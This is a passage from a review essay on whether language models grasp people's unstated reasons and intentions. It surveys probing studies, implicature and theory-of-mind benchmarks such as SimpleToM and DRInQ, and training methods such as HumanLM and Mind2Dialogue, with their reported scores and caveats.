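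An association between a character's name and a drink can't easily explain that result, because the model produced an answer that only the proposed mechanism predicts. In another test, the story included a sentence about whether one character could see the other. Replacing the activations for that sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to whatever the character would have seen. So the model keeps track of who has seen what, and its answers depend on this. But the stories state everything needed to work out the beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can infer an unstated motive. It also doesn't show that pretraining alone produces the mechanism, because the model had been trained as an assistant.

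There is less evidence from inside commercial systems, because few outsiders can examine their activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model needs such concepts to work out why an angry customer is writing, but it can have them and still infer the wrong reason.

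### How far real models fall short

All these versions of the argument are easiest to defend for a perfect predictor, and real models are far from perfect. Jerpelea's student had about 100 million tokens of text in which to find a single hidden variable, and still did clearly worse than the ideal observer. Part of the gap exists because the observer had the other model's exact word probabilities in advance. A chatbot also lacks that advantage, because it never gets the true probabilities of what people say for each possible reason. Andreas points out that learning hidden variables without labels often settles on wrong values, sometimes because several answers fit the data equally well. He also notes that a network does a fixed amount of computation per word, while working out how someone will pursue a goal can require a long search.

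A model can also lower its loss without inferring much. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this possibility by comparing models with a shortcut that uses only the last few tokens. In the short story example, a model that had merely learned to expect requests for criticism after the word "competition" would predict the third message quite well. It would go wrong if the woman wrote "The competition closed last Friday", because asking about the ending would then be too late to help. People rely on such cues too, so using one doesn't prove that a model has failed to infer the reason. To find out whether it has, researchers have to test cases where the cue and the reason lead to different predictions.

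Shortcuts also make probes hard to interpret. Researchers have used probes to read traits of the user from a model's activations, as *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) does for 13 attributes in three open models. But the wording of a message may already give the trait away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the same thing, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the whole input:

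share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg reexamined four well-known studies this way. They had reported finding representations of places on the map, the board position in Othello, whether a statement is true, and a user's demographic traits. Some of these claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others. A probe's accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that the model has inferred anything.

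Kwon's results hold up fairly well under this comparison. The probes of implied intentions closed between 63 and 86 per cent of the gap between the word-count baseline and perfect accuracy. Jerpelea's result depends more on the choice of baseline. The student closed 71 per cent of the gap between random guessing and the ideal observer, but only 24 per cent of the gap between the control model and the observer. It had learned which words went with each direction much better than it had learned the ring.

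Even a representation that affects the output may be fragile. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. Changing the activations that encoded a character's belief changed the models' performance, including on tasks that the probe had not been trained for. But the representation of the character's belief also shifted when the researchers reworded the prompt in ways that should have made no difference. The representation of what was true in the story was much more stable.

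A model also does not always act on an intention that it represents. When the sender in Kwon's experiment wanted recognition, three of the six models withheld unrequested feedback only 57 to 65 per cent of the time, although the probe identified the intention perfectly. When Kwon pushed these models' activations towards "wants recognition" as they wrote, the figures rose to between 85 and 98 per cent. On the two models where Kwon tried 48 random pushes of the same size, none had as much effect.

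It's less clear what the push did. On the same two models, it also made replies less likely to criticise when the sender had asked for criticism, from 77 and 80 per cent of the time to 7 and 12 per cent. It may have discouraged criticism in general more than it conveyed an intention. Kwon disagrees, because the direction of the push was almost unrelated to a second direction that tracked whether a reply contained feedback. When Kwon tried to repeat the result with people who wanted either sympathy or a solution, the probe still identified the intention 71 to 86 per cent of the time, but pushing the activations worked no better than random pushes.

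Instructions also had uneven effects. Telling one of the three models what the sender wanted raised its figure from 65 to 93 per cent. Telling it only to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 per cent, perhaps because a model trained as an assistant responds to almost any request for attention as if it were a request for help.

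## Tests of whether models grasp why something was said

Most researchers who want to know whether a model grasps people's reasons test its behaviour. They give it a conversation, change something that ought to matter and check whether its predictions or answers change to match. These tests work on commercial systems whose internals outsiders can't inspect, and people can take them too. But a model can answer correctly because of a cue in the wording or a tendency to say yes, and it can answer wrongly because the question was unlike anything in its training.

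### Scrambled conversations

A chatbot that ignores most of a conversation can't be using it to work out why the other person said something. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) looked for this fault in networks much like the ones Li criticized. They trained an LSTM sequence-to-sequence model, a version of it with attention and a small transformer on four collections of dialogues. They damaged the earlier messages in ten ways, for instance by reversing their order, removing every noun or shuffling the words within each message. They measured how much worse the networks became at predicting the recorded reply. If a network predicts just as well after the damage, it wasn't using the information the damage removed.

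In one dialogue, a customer asks for a Chinese-style silk coat, and the shop assistant leads the way to some handmade ones. The LSTM with attention generated the reply "How much is it?" It generated the same reply after the researchers shuffled the words in every message, so that the assistant's last one began "are handmade . way please". Across a collection of everyday conversations, shuffling the words raised the transformer's perplexity only from 28.7 to 28.9, while the plain LSTM's rose from 32.9 to 36.3.

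So the transformer, at least, was largely ignoring the order of words in a message. Word order can matter to reasons: "the exam is before the party" and "the party is before the exam" contain the same words, but only the second gives a good reason to skip the party. In the coat dialogue, though, the customer's reason is still clear after the words are shuffled. Anyone who saw "buy", "silk" and "coat" in any order could guess that a question about the price might follow. Sankar and colleagues report no comparison with people.

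Some kinds of damage mattered a great deal. In a game where two players had to find out which friend they had in common, the perplexity of the LSTM with attention rose from 10.6 to 42.7 when it was given only the last message. The networks could evidently use earlier messages when the reply depended on them, and perhaps small talk depends on them less. The networks were also tiny by later standards, and their largest training set had about 13,000 dialogues.

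### Valid explanations and broken ones

Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues (2021) tested for reasons more directly in *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation*. They treated the common sense behind a reply as a hidden variable and wrote it as a sentence. In their main example, a woman who has found a buyer for her house says that she is very happy and that she knew hiring an estate agent was a good idea. One explanation of her reply is "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy".

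When the researchers asked people to write such explanations, the results varied too much to use, so they used a language model trained on explanations of events in short stories. It wrote five for each of 1,200 dialogues, covering events, emotions, places, possessions and personal attributes. Three people then checked each explanation, and the researchers kept it only if all three found it relevant, plausible and more than a repetition of an earlier message. Of the 6,000 candidates, only 37 per cent were judged plausible, and the test uses the 1,560 that met all three criteria.

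The researchers broke the logic of each valid explanation in three ways. They swapped cause and effect ("I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house"), negated the link ("does not cause"), or substituted an explanation that the human checkers had rejected. Writing E for the valid explanation, E′ for the broken one, and H and R for the dialogue and the reply as before, they made two comparisons:

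P(R | E, H) > P(R | E′, H)

P(E | H, R) > P(E′ | H, R)

The upper line holds if the reply is more probable after the valid explanation than after the broken one. For the lower line, the researchers continued the dialogue with the question "why" and compared how probable each explanation was as the answer.

BlenderBot, a chatbot trained on conversation, gave the reply a higher probability after the valid explanation than after an invalid one in 46 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the collection of dialogues, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It scored 58 to 60 per cent when explaining the reply. DialoGPT, trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, scored 57 to 64 per cent when predicting the reply and 46 to 49 per cent when explaining it. People scored between 90 and 100 per cent on both tasks, though they were tested on only 5 per cent of the dialogues.

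When the researchers scrambled explanations or dropped words from them, DialoGPT preferred the intact version as an answer to "why" over 90 per cent of the time. It could recognise grammatical English but could not tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one, which is close to what Li would have predicted for a system that had learned only which words follow which.

Predicting the reply is a doubtful test, because an explanation should hardly change the reply's probability if the model had already inferred why the woman was happy. The "why" test avoids this problem, but its format is unnatural, since nobody in a chat says that finding a buyer "causes I am so happy". Zhou and colleagues checked whether the format was to blame by fine-tuning one model on half of the explanations and testing it on the rest, and it still got only about 60 per cent right. A larger version of the same model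 did no better against broken logic than a smaller one. In the "why" test, DialoGPT also rated the negated explanation as more likely about 70 per cent of the time, which suggests a bias towards certain wordings. The poor scores therefore probably reflect a real weakness of these chatbots, although the format accounts for some of the gap between them and people.

### "I have to work"

A test with 600 short exchanges shows more clearly what different kinds of training contribute. In one exchange, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he answers "I have to work". His refusal is an implicature, something he conveys without literally saying it. With no "Sorry" to signal the refusal, the listener needs much the same chain of common sense as in Li's exam example.

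Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, turned each exchange into a pair of sentences. One reports Esther's question and Juan's answer and ends "which means no", and the other ends "which means yes". A model gets the item right if it gives the "no" sentence a higher probability. Neither ending has to be the model's most likely continuation, so a model that gave "no" a probability of 2 per cent and "yes" 1 per cent would still be marked right. For GPT-4 and ChatGPT, whose probabilities weren't available, the researchers asked for a yes or no instead. They used six phrasings of every item and averaged the results.

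With no worked examples in the prompt, people got 86.2 per cent right on average and GPT-4 got 81.8. Models that had only been pretrained scored between 51 and 61 per cent. BlenderBot, the only model fine-tuned on dialogue, got 53.4 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, since random answers to 600 items would score between 46 and 54 per cent about 19 times in 20. Two models fine-tuned on standard language tasks, with one instruction for each task, scored 56 and 61 per cent. Models fine-tuned with a new instruction for every example, including GPT-4, scored between 60 and 82 per cent.

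Li's argument may explain why training on conversation helps least with a test about conversation. When Juan turns Esther down by saying "I have to work", a real Esther would write "shame" or "next week, then" rather than "so that means no". A model trained on her messages learns to predict such replies and gets almost no practice at stating what Juan meant. A novel or a letter is more likely to report that he turned her down. Instructions written afresh for each example are more varied still, and Ruis and colleagues suspect that this variety is why they help.

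If that is the reason, BlenderBot's score may reflect the form of the question more than the model's ability. A chatbot could be quite good at replying "shame" rather than "see you there" without being able to complete a sentence that breaks off at "which means". BlenderBot's accuracy barely changed with the phrasing or when the prompt included worked examples, as one would expect if it gave nearly the same answer to every item. Testing it on the choice between the two replies would be fairer, and closer to what Li wanted from a chatbot in A's place.

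One dialogue model is also too few to support a conclusion about dialogue training. BlenderBot had 2.7 billion parameters, while some of the other models tested had more than 170 billion. GPT-2-xl, a base model with about 1.5 billion, did slightly worse than BlenderBot, at 51.3 per cent. BlenderBot's score is therefore roughly what one would expect from its size, whatever its training data. Isolating the effect of conversation would require testing the same model before and after it was trained on conversation. Ruis and colleagues made that comparison for instruction tuning, using a 52-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere. Given one worked example, the model scored 63.0 per cent before instruction tuning and 72.8 per cent after. With no examples, the difference was under 2 percentage points.

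The worked examples seem to have taught models the form of the answer rather than how to interpret people, since scores didn't fall when the researchers put random answers into the examples. Written-out reasoning helped GPT-4 more, raising its score to 86.5 per cent, level with people. In one item, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it." GPT-4 took this as a no in all six phrasings. After reasoning that a bus must exist to be unreliable, it answered yes in five of the six.

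Most models had more difficulty when the meaning depended on the situation. "Some", in answer to "You know all these people?", nearly always implies "not all". A listener will understand "I've gotta get up early" as turning down a nightcap only if they know that a late drink makes for a hard morning. People also found this second kind of item harder, but for GPT-4 the gap between the two kinds stayed large even with worked examples. The second kind is closest to the exam and party examples, so GPT-4's overall score of 81.8 per cent slightly overstates how well it grasps why something was said.

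### Which stage of training teaches it

Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining hadn't yet produced this kind of understanding on its own. That would fit a strict reading of premise 4, since pretraining is the stage that most purely imitates text. Yu, Zeng and colleagues reran the test on newer base models in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) and got a different result. The last column of the table shows where each score falls between guessing (50 per cent) and the human average.

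| System | Training | Correct | Share of the way to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned on dialogue | 53.4% | 9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | Pretraining only | 57.7% | 21% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | Pretraining only | 63.8% | 38% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | Pretraining only | 69.5% | 54% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | Pretraining only | 75.5% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | Pretraining and later stages | 81.8% | 88% |

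The smallest Qwen 3 model outscores GPT-3 with about a three-hundredth of its parameters. Yu and colleagues credit the amount and quality of its training text, which totaled 36 trillion tokens. Other explanations are that newer models may have trained on some of the exchanges, which have been public since 2020, and that pretraining data can now include text written by other models. Even so, these scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that predicting text can't teach a model what people leave unsaid, since training on more and better text closed most of a gap that looked like a fixed limit in 2022.

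A yes-or-no answer is weak evidence that a model grasps someone's reasons, so Yu and colleagues also had models explain them. In one item, two coworkers are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The other might reply "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes. The model has to explain what the speaker is doing by giving one of these replies and why they might prefer it to the other. A good answer would mention that the joke suits coworkers who get on well, and that admitting to laziness is more open.

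The study covered 22 models, many of them the same network at successive stages of training. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10. Supervised fine-tuning usually raised the score, and training on preferred and rejected replies raised it further, to 8 or more in most cases. When versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model were compared directly, the fine-tuned version beat the base version 73 per cent of the time and lost to the preference-trained version 80 per cent of the time. In one exception to this pattern, the base version with 32 billion parameters beat the fine-tuned one in 57 per cent of comparisons.

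The marks should be treated with some caution. GPT-4o wrote both the replies and the reference explanations, and three of the researchers approved about half of those explanations. GPT-4.1, which did the marking, agreed fairly well with human markers on a sample. But an explanation could also gain marks by sounding like GPT-4o, and training on preferences tends to produce that fluent, thorough style. No people took the test, so we don't know whether 8 out of 10 is a good score. The score does fit the pattern in the yes-or-no results, where imitation provides much of the ability and later training adds to it or makes it easier to draw out.

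### One question in several settings

A model might interpret "I have to work" correctly by learning that mentions of work usually go with refusals. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) makes this shortcut less useful by keeping the words the same and changing the situation. "Don't you feel cold?" can be a real question, an offer to turn on the heating or a criticism of someone's clothes. In one item, a timid house guest says it to a host who is sitting by an open, draughty window. The model chooses among five meanings the question could have in some setting, including "Please close the window" and "You should put on a jacket".

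The researchers wrote 30 everyday questions and had GPT-4o expand them to 300 and invent the settings. They showed the items to people and kept the 819 on which at least four out of five agreed about the meaning. On a harder subset of 400, OpenAI's o3 chose the same meaning as people 67 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 65 per cent of the time and GPT-5 62 per cent. Human annotators averaged 88 per cent, and random guessing would score 20 per cent. Asking the models to justify their choice before making it changed the results very little.

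In many of their mistakes, the models read too much into a detail. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who has ignored a child's request for louder music looks sheepish and asks for the volume to be turned down. People took this as a request to lower the volume, but the model interpreted it as an apology for not having considered the child's love of music.

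These errors differ from those of the chatbots that Zhou and colleagues tested. The models here identify an unstated reason that fits, but they misjudge how much the evidence supports it. People assume that a brother or sister means well unless they have cause to think otherwise, and they rarely have occasion to state this common-sense assumption.

The difference of more than 20 points comes partly from how the researchers chose the items. They put some in the hard subset because models and people had disagreed about them, so the models were bound to do badly there. They also kept an item only if at least 80 per cent of its annotators agreed, which set a minimum for the human score. On the full set, GPT-4o reached 82 per cent. Smaller models improved a lot when the instructions told them how to reason, with GPT-5-nano rising from 41 to 73 per cent.

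The test's definition of a correct answer is also open to question. GPT-4o wrote each setting to suggest a particular meaning, but the official answer is the one most readers chose, and on the hardest items the readers usually disagreed with GPT-4o. If a person had written the setting, we might say the readers had misunderstood. The test measures agreement with an ordinary listener, which is reasonable to want from a chatbot, but an ordinary listener can be wrong about why somebody spoke.

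### Taking an implication back

If Juan answers an invitation with "I have to work" and then adds "but only until six", he may be coming after all. Someone who understood that work was his reason for declining should notice that the reason no longer applies. Philosophers call this cancelling an implicature, and Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) based a test on it in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*. In one item, a person offers help and is told that a friend was looking for someone to do a certain job, which implies that the person could help by doing it. The speaker then cancels that implication by adding "Though they must be done by now."

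The 271 items include 144 constructed exchanges of this kind and 50 from recorded telephone conversations. The rest are mostly sentences where "some" implies "not all", along with excerpts from newspaper articles. For each item, the model labels the implied statement true or false both before and after the cancellation.

On the constructed exchanges, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on did best among the models, accepting the implied statement in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for people. On the telephone conversations, people accepted the implied statement in 78 per cent of cases. The study's headline comparison includes only the largest model of each type, and the best of these scored 60 per cent. In the full results, a version of Qwen 3 with only 4 billion parameters scored 78 per cent, the same as people.

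A control experiment suggests that this small model didn't understand telephone conversations better than GPT-5.4 did. The researchers removed the conversation and asked the models whether the implied statement was true. The "alone" columns in this table give the results.

| Model | Constructed | Constructed, alone | Telephone | Telephone, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 81% | 44% | 44% | 20% |
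| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 77% | 88% | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 59% | 91% | 78% | 58% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 71% | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 91% | not tested | 78% | not tested |

Without seeing the conversations, Gemma 3 accepted every one of the constructed statements, even those nobody could know to be true, such as that a stranger's friend needs help with a job. The correct answer in this part of the test is always "true", so a model that tends to say "true" scores well. The smallest Qwen 3, which tends to say "false", scored zero. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues interpret the control as evidence that models rely on prior beliefs. This is plausible for "some" and "not all", where nine of the models were right every time without seeing the sentence. For the conversations, a tendency to answer "true" explains the results at least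 as well.

GPT-5.4 was the exception, accepting 44 per cent of the constructed statements without the conversation and 81 per cent with it, so it was clearly using what the speakers had said. Llama 3.3 did worse with the conversation than without it, and its 60 per cent on the telephone items is weak evidence about whether it had understood them.

The scores for people and models are also only loosely comparable, because the two were tested differently. People rated how likely each statement was on a scale of 1 to 7, and the researchers counted an implicature as recognized if its average rating was above the raters' own usual level. Half of the statements that people rated had been cancelled, which lowered that usual level. The models, by contrast, had to call the statement true outright. For some of the telephone items, "false" may be a cautious answer. For example, one speaker mentions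 living close to a golf course, and the implied statement is that the family golfs near home. With only 50 telephone items, each score also has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points.

After a cancellation, a model should consider the implied statement less likely. GPT-5.4 did so for only 36 per cent of the telephone items, while people did for 92 per cent. Most of this difference arises before the cancellation, because GPT-5.4 had accepted the implied statement in only 22 of the 50 telephone items. The researchers estimated its probabilities by asking each question ten times, so if it had answered "false" all ten times, the estimate could not fall. When GPT-5.4 had accepted a statement, it lowered its estimate nearly as often as people did. It did so for 17 of the 22 telephone items, or 77 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for people. On the constructed items, the figures were 95 per cent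 for GPT-5.4 and 99 per cent for people.

This study tested the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of these tests of implicature. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the remaining gap of about 10 points on constructed exchanges may already be smaller. Real conversation was still much harder for the models, but the scores there are too unreliable to show how much harder.

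### Knowing what Mary knows

A model can also identify what is in someone's mind and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, which human checkers approved from 3,600 written by language models. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Mary can't see into the can, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable.

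| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

All three questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far lower when judging whether the behaviour was reasonable, so they must have been making the same mistake repeatedly. They judged Mary as though she knew what the reader knows. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden in it, and her neighbour sees the toolbox. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first and alert animal control, even though the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

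When the researchers reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own earlier answer that Mary didn't know, its score for predicting behaviour rose from 67 to 97 per cent, and its score for judging behaviour rose from 25 to 84 per cent. Telling the models in general terms to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped. The reminder only repeated a fact that Claude had already produced, so Claude had previously failed to apply that fact. In Kwon's experiment, too, some models often failed to act on an intention that they represented.

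The near-perfect scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the main character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would score 100 per cent. The version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 92 per cent, while the version with 3 billion scored 62. The correct judgement is always that the behaviour was reasonable, so a tendency to say no would lower that score while raising the first. The question about what Mary will do doesn't have this problem, because neither answer is a yes or a no. Most models still did much worse on it than on the question about what she knows.

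The stories may also make the mistake more likely. Writers normally mention mould because it will matter later, and in most stories that begin this way someone is about to find it. A model that has learned from text how stories continue may therefore predict trouble at the checkout. People expect trouble too, but they can set that expectation aside when asked about Mary. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do, although the researchers had kept only stories for which all three human checkers agreed on the likely behaviour.

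Every model in the table had gone through later stages of training, including reinforcement learning for several, so these results can't count as evidence against imitation alone. GPT-5 came after o1-preview but predicted behaviour less well. If the gap came only from copying people's words, more training of other kinds would probably have closed it by then.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models lack the ability to apply what they know about people or have it and fail to use it. They tested three small open models. On the stories about Mary and others like her, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 correctly answered 99.4 per cent of questions about what characters knew and 28.9 per cent of questions about what they would do. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2 per cent. It rose to 69.7 per cent when the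 researchers combined the reminder with adjusting some of the model's parameters on an answered question before each new one. Gu and colleagues had reported 88 and 39 per cent for the same model on the same two questions, so how questions are worded and answers are scored can shift results by about 10 points in either direction.

The improvement with a reminder suggests that at least part of the ability was already there. But the gap was much smaller on two other sets of stories, and on one of them Qwen 2.5 did better at applying mental states than at naming them. Help with one kind of question also didn't reliably improve answers to another. Showing Llama an answered question from the same family of stories raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour from 28.9 to 66.0 per cent, but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. If the example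 had taught the model that people act on what they believe, both scores should have risen.

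## Training on reasons as well as words

If a learner misses people's reasons because transcripts leave them out, adding reasons to the training data should help. Researchers have been trying this since at least 2017, and the hard part has been finding reasons to add.

The first attempts used lists of everyday facts. In *Augmenting End-to-End Dialogue Systems with Commonsense Knowledge* (2017), Tom Young and colleagues took a network that picked replies to Twitter messages and connected it to ConceptNet, a large public database of such facts. For each message, the network looked up facts about its words and used them along with the message to compare possible replies. It picked the right reply more often than a similar network without the database. But looking up "exam" returns much the same facts regardless of why the speaker mentioned one.

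*Think Before You Speak* (2022), by Pei Zhou and colleagues, had a dialogue model write out unstated knowledge first and then a reply that used it. Human judges found the knowledge sensible and relevant about 85 per cent of the time, and the replies more informative than those of ordinary dialogue models. This method is fairly close to the "logic deduction model" that Li proposed, but it covers only common sense and not a speaker's own aims and feelings, which aren't in any database.

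### HumanLM

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model on reasons as well as words. The model predicts how a particular person will reply to something, such as a news report. Its task is the same as the 2015 chatbot's, except that it usually also gets a short profile of the person, written by another model from that person's earlier replies. It is intended for trying out policies, articles or products on simulated readers.

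Wu and colleagues divide what lies behind a reply into six kinds of state:

- belief, what the person thinks is true
- goal, what they want to achieve
- value, what they care about in general
- stance, the position they take in this case
- emotion
- communication, how they put the reply together, for instance whether they are direct or sarcastic

Value and stance can come apart. In their example, someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real.

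Training starts from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. The model receives a post and a profile and writes several answers describing one kind of state, such as the person's stance. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, then compares each answer with what the person actually wrote and scores how well it fits, from 0 to 1. It scores the answers side by side because, when it scored them one at a time, it tended to give vague answers the same score as precise ones. Reinforcement learning then makes the better answers more probable. The model also practises writing whole replies after reasoning about the person's states, and GPT-5-mini scores those in the same way.

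Scoring the states separately gives the model feedback on which parts of a comment it got right. Suppose a real comment sympathizes with the victims of a fire, opposes a government policy and mocks the minister. One predicted comment gets only the sympathy right and another gets only the mockery right. Both deserve about a third of the marks, so a single score for the whole comment doesn't show which part was right, while a separate score for stance shows whether the model got the stance right.

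The data contain 216,000 responses from 26,000 users, including YouTube comments on news videos, Amazon book reviews, Reddit opinions on strangers' family disputes, comments on political blogs, messages to AI assistants, and emails from the energy company Enron. For testing, Wu and colleagues used a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. It picks out up to three key points in the real reply, rates how well the prediction covers each one, and deducts marks for anything unsupported. A prediction that fully covers one point, half covers another and misses the third gets 50 out of 100 before deductions.

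| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 9.5 |
| Plain imitation of the real replies | 6.5 |
| Imitation with synthetic thoughts | 8.6 |
| Reward for the whole reply only, with reasoning | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

All the scores are low, since nobody can predict a stranger's comment very well, but plain imitation left the model worse than no training at all. When Wu and colleagues examined the imitating model's output, they found that it matched people's tone but was too long and often took the opposite view to the real person's, though they don't say how often. This is close to what Li feared, that a system would learn how people talk without learning what they mean.

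For the synthetic thoughts, GPT-5-mini read each real reply and made up thinking that could have led to it. The model then learned to reproduce the thinking and the reply together. Copying these reasons helped, but only enough to match the 8.4 that the original model scored when allowed to reason first.

Most of the improvement over plain imitation came from rewarding the content of the whole reply, which accounts for 3.9 of the 6.7 points between plain imitation and HumanLM. The other 2.8 points are associated with the separate scores for states. Li's modest conclusion depends on some other method doing better than copying, and both of these methods did.

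The comparison somewhat favours the rewarded models, because the test marks a reply on its key points and they had practised for that kind of marking, while the imitating models had practised matching words. A third judge, Gemini 3 Pro, ranked the methods consistently with the second on the political comments, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge. But it may depend on the kind of writing. Wu and colleagues also scored how well each method's output matched the six kinds of state. On messages to AI assistants, plain imitation got 9.9, ahead of both the original model (7.6) and imitation with thoughts (6.2). HumanLM got 10.8, slightly behind the 11.4 of a model rewarded for whole replies without any reasoning. These messages are the closest part of the data to back-and-forth conversation, which is what Li was writing about, and they give the weakest case against imitation. They are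 also the only part without user profiles, so the models had less information for working out anyone's state.

Human judges preferred HumanLM as well. Wu and colleagues asked 111 people to write their own reply to a Reddit post and then compare it with three simulated ones. They chose HumanLM's reply as the most similar to their own 41.4 per cent of the time, against 30.6 per cent for the original model with reasoning and 27.9 per cent for the model rewarded only for whole replies. These judges knew what they had meant, which a language model could not know from reading their comments. However, none of the three systems had learned by imitation, so the study supports scoring the states but does not show how an imitating model would have done.

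### Mind2Dialogue

Unlike a simulated user, an assistant has to respond well to a person whose reasons it can't see. The ideal training example would be a reply from someone who knew those reasons. Old friends often reply to each other with that knowledge, but their conversations are private. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing the users.

GPT-4o-mini writes both sides of the conversation. It keeps a written record of an imaginary user's state, including unresolved goals, values, practical constraints, mood and trust in the assistant. At each turn, it updates the record and uses it to write the user's next message. Then, acting as a teacher, it uses the same record to write the assistant's reply. A smaller student model gets the conversation without the record and learns to produce the teacher's reply.

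A user might ask for help with a resignation letter. According to the record, she is leaving to look after her father and hopes to return in a year, so the teacher suggests a sentence about possibly coming back. The student sees her request, an earlier remark about hospital visits and the teacher's suggestion. After enough examples like this, it may learn to take such remarks into account.

The training set had 3,312 examples of this kind and 4,932 questions and answers about the simulated users. Wang and colleagues trained three open models on it, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage correct before and after training.

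| Test | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a reply that follows the user's preferences | 23.4 → 56.8 | 24.5 → 65.4 | 52.5 → 79.1 |
| Choosing the reply that suits the user | 32.0 → 42.0 | 23.9 → 37.5 | 30.1 → 40.3 |
| Saying what a character believes | 31.0 → 44.0 | 18.5 → 43.3 | 30.2 → 22.0 |
| Saying what a character will do | 23.5 → 31.0 | 39.5 → 57.3 | 59.2 → 52.2 |

The last two rows come from BigToM, a set of short stories in which a character either notices an important change or doesn't. A model scores only if it answers correctly in both cases. OLMo got worse on these stories while getting much better at serving users, and Wang and colleagues can't explain why. It improved slightly on another test of beliefs, from 78.1 to 80.3 per cent, so it hadn't lost the ability altogether. Still, a model can evidently get better at serving users without getting better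 at working out what people think. Similarly, some models correctly identified what Mary knew about the mouldy crisps but failed to use that information.

Training Llama on the two kinds of example separately had different effects. The teacher's replies alone raised its score for following preferences to 66.0 per cent, while the questions alone left it at 22.7. Its average score on three tests about beliefs and actions rose from 40.5 per cent to 46.3 with the replies and to 52.3 with the questions. There were more questions than replies, which may account for some of the questions' larger gain.

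The student in Mind2Dialogue still learns by imitation, because Wang and colleagues trained it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using the same objective as Vinyals and Le. But the replies it copied came from a writer who knew what the user wanted, and training on them helped a lot. So the quality of the examples matters as well as the method, and some of the faults attributed to imitation may come from the examples developers have given their models.

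The published results don't directly show how much the teacher's inside knowledge contributed, because they don't include a second student trained on replies from the same teacher without the record. GPT-4o-mini, the teacher, scored only 21.1 per cent on following preferences when tested like any other model. Its Qwen student scored 56.8 per cent, so the student didn't just learn the teacher's usual abilities. But any few thousand examples in which preferences mattered might have taught it to take them into account.

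Copying a teacher who knows more than the student also has the drawback illustrated by the motorway drivers and the helpdesk worker. Wang and colleagues' analysis implies that the best possible student reproduces the average of the teacher's replies over every state that fits the visible conversation, which is the hidden-variable formula. Suppose two users ask for a resignation letter in identical words, one because she has found a better job and the other because she is ill. The teacher congratulates the first and sympathises with the second. A student that can't tell them apart learns to do each half the time, when it should ask what the reason is. Wang and colleagues warn that such models may be overconfident about people's mental states, and they leave drawing out real users' intentions to future work.

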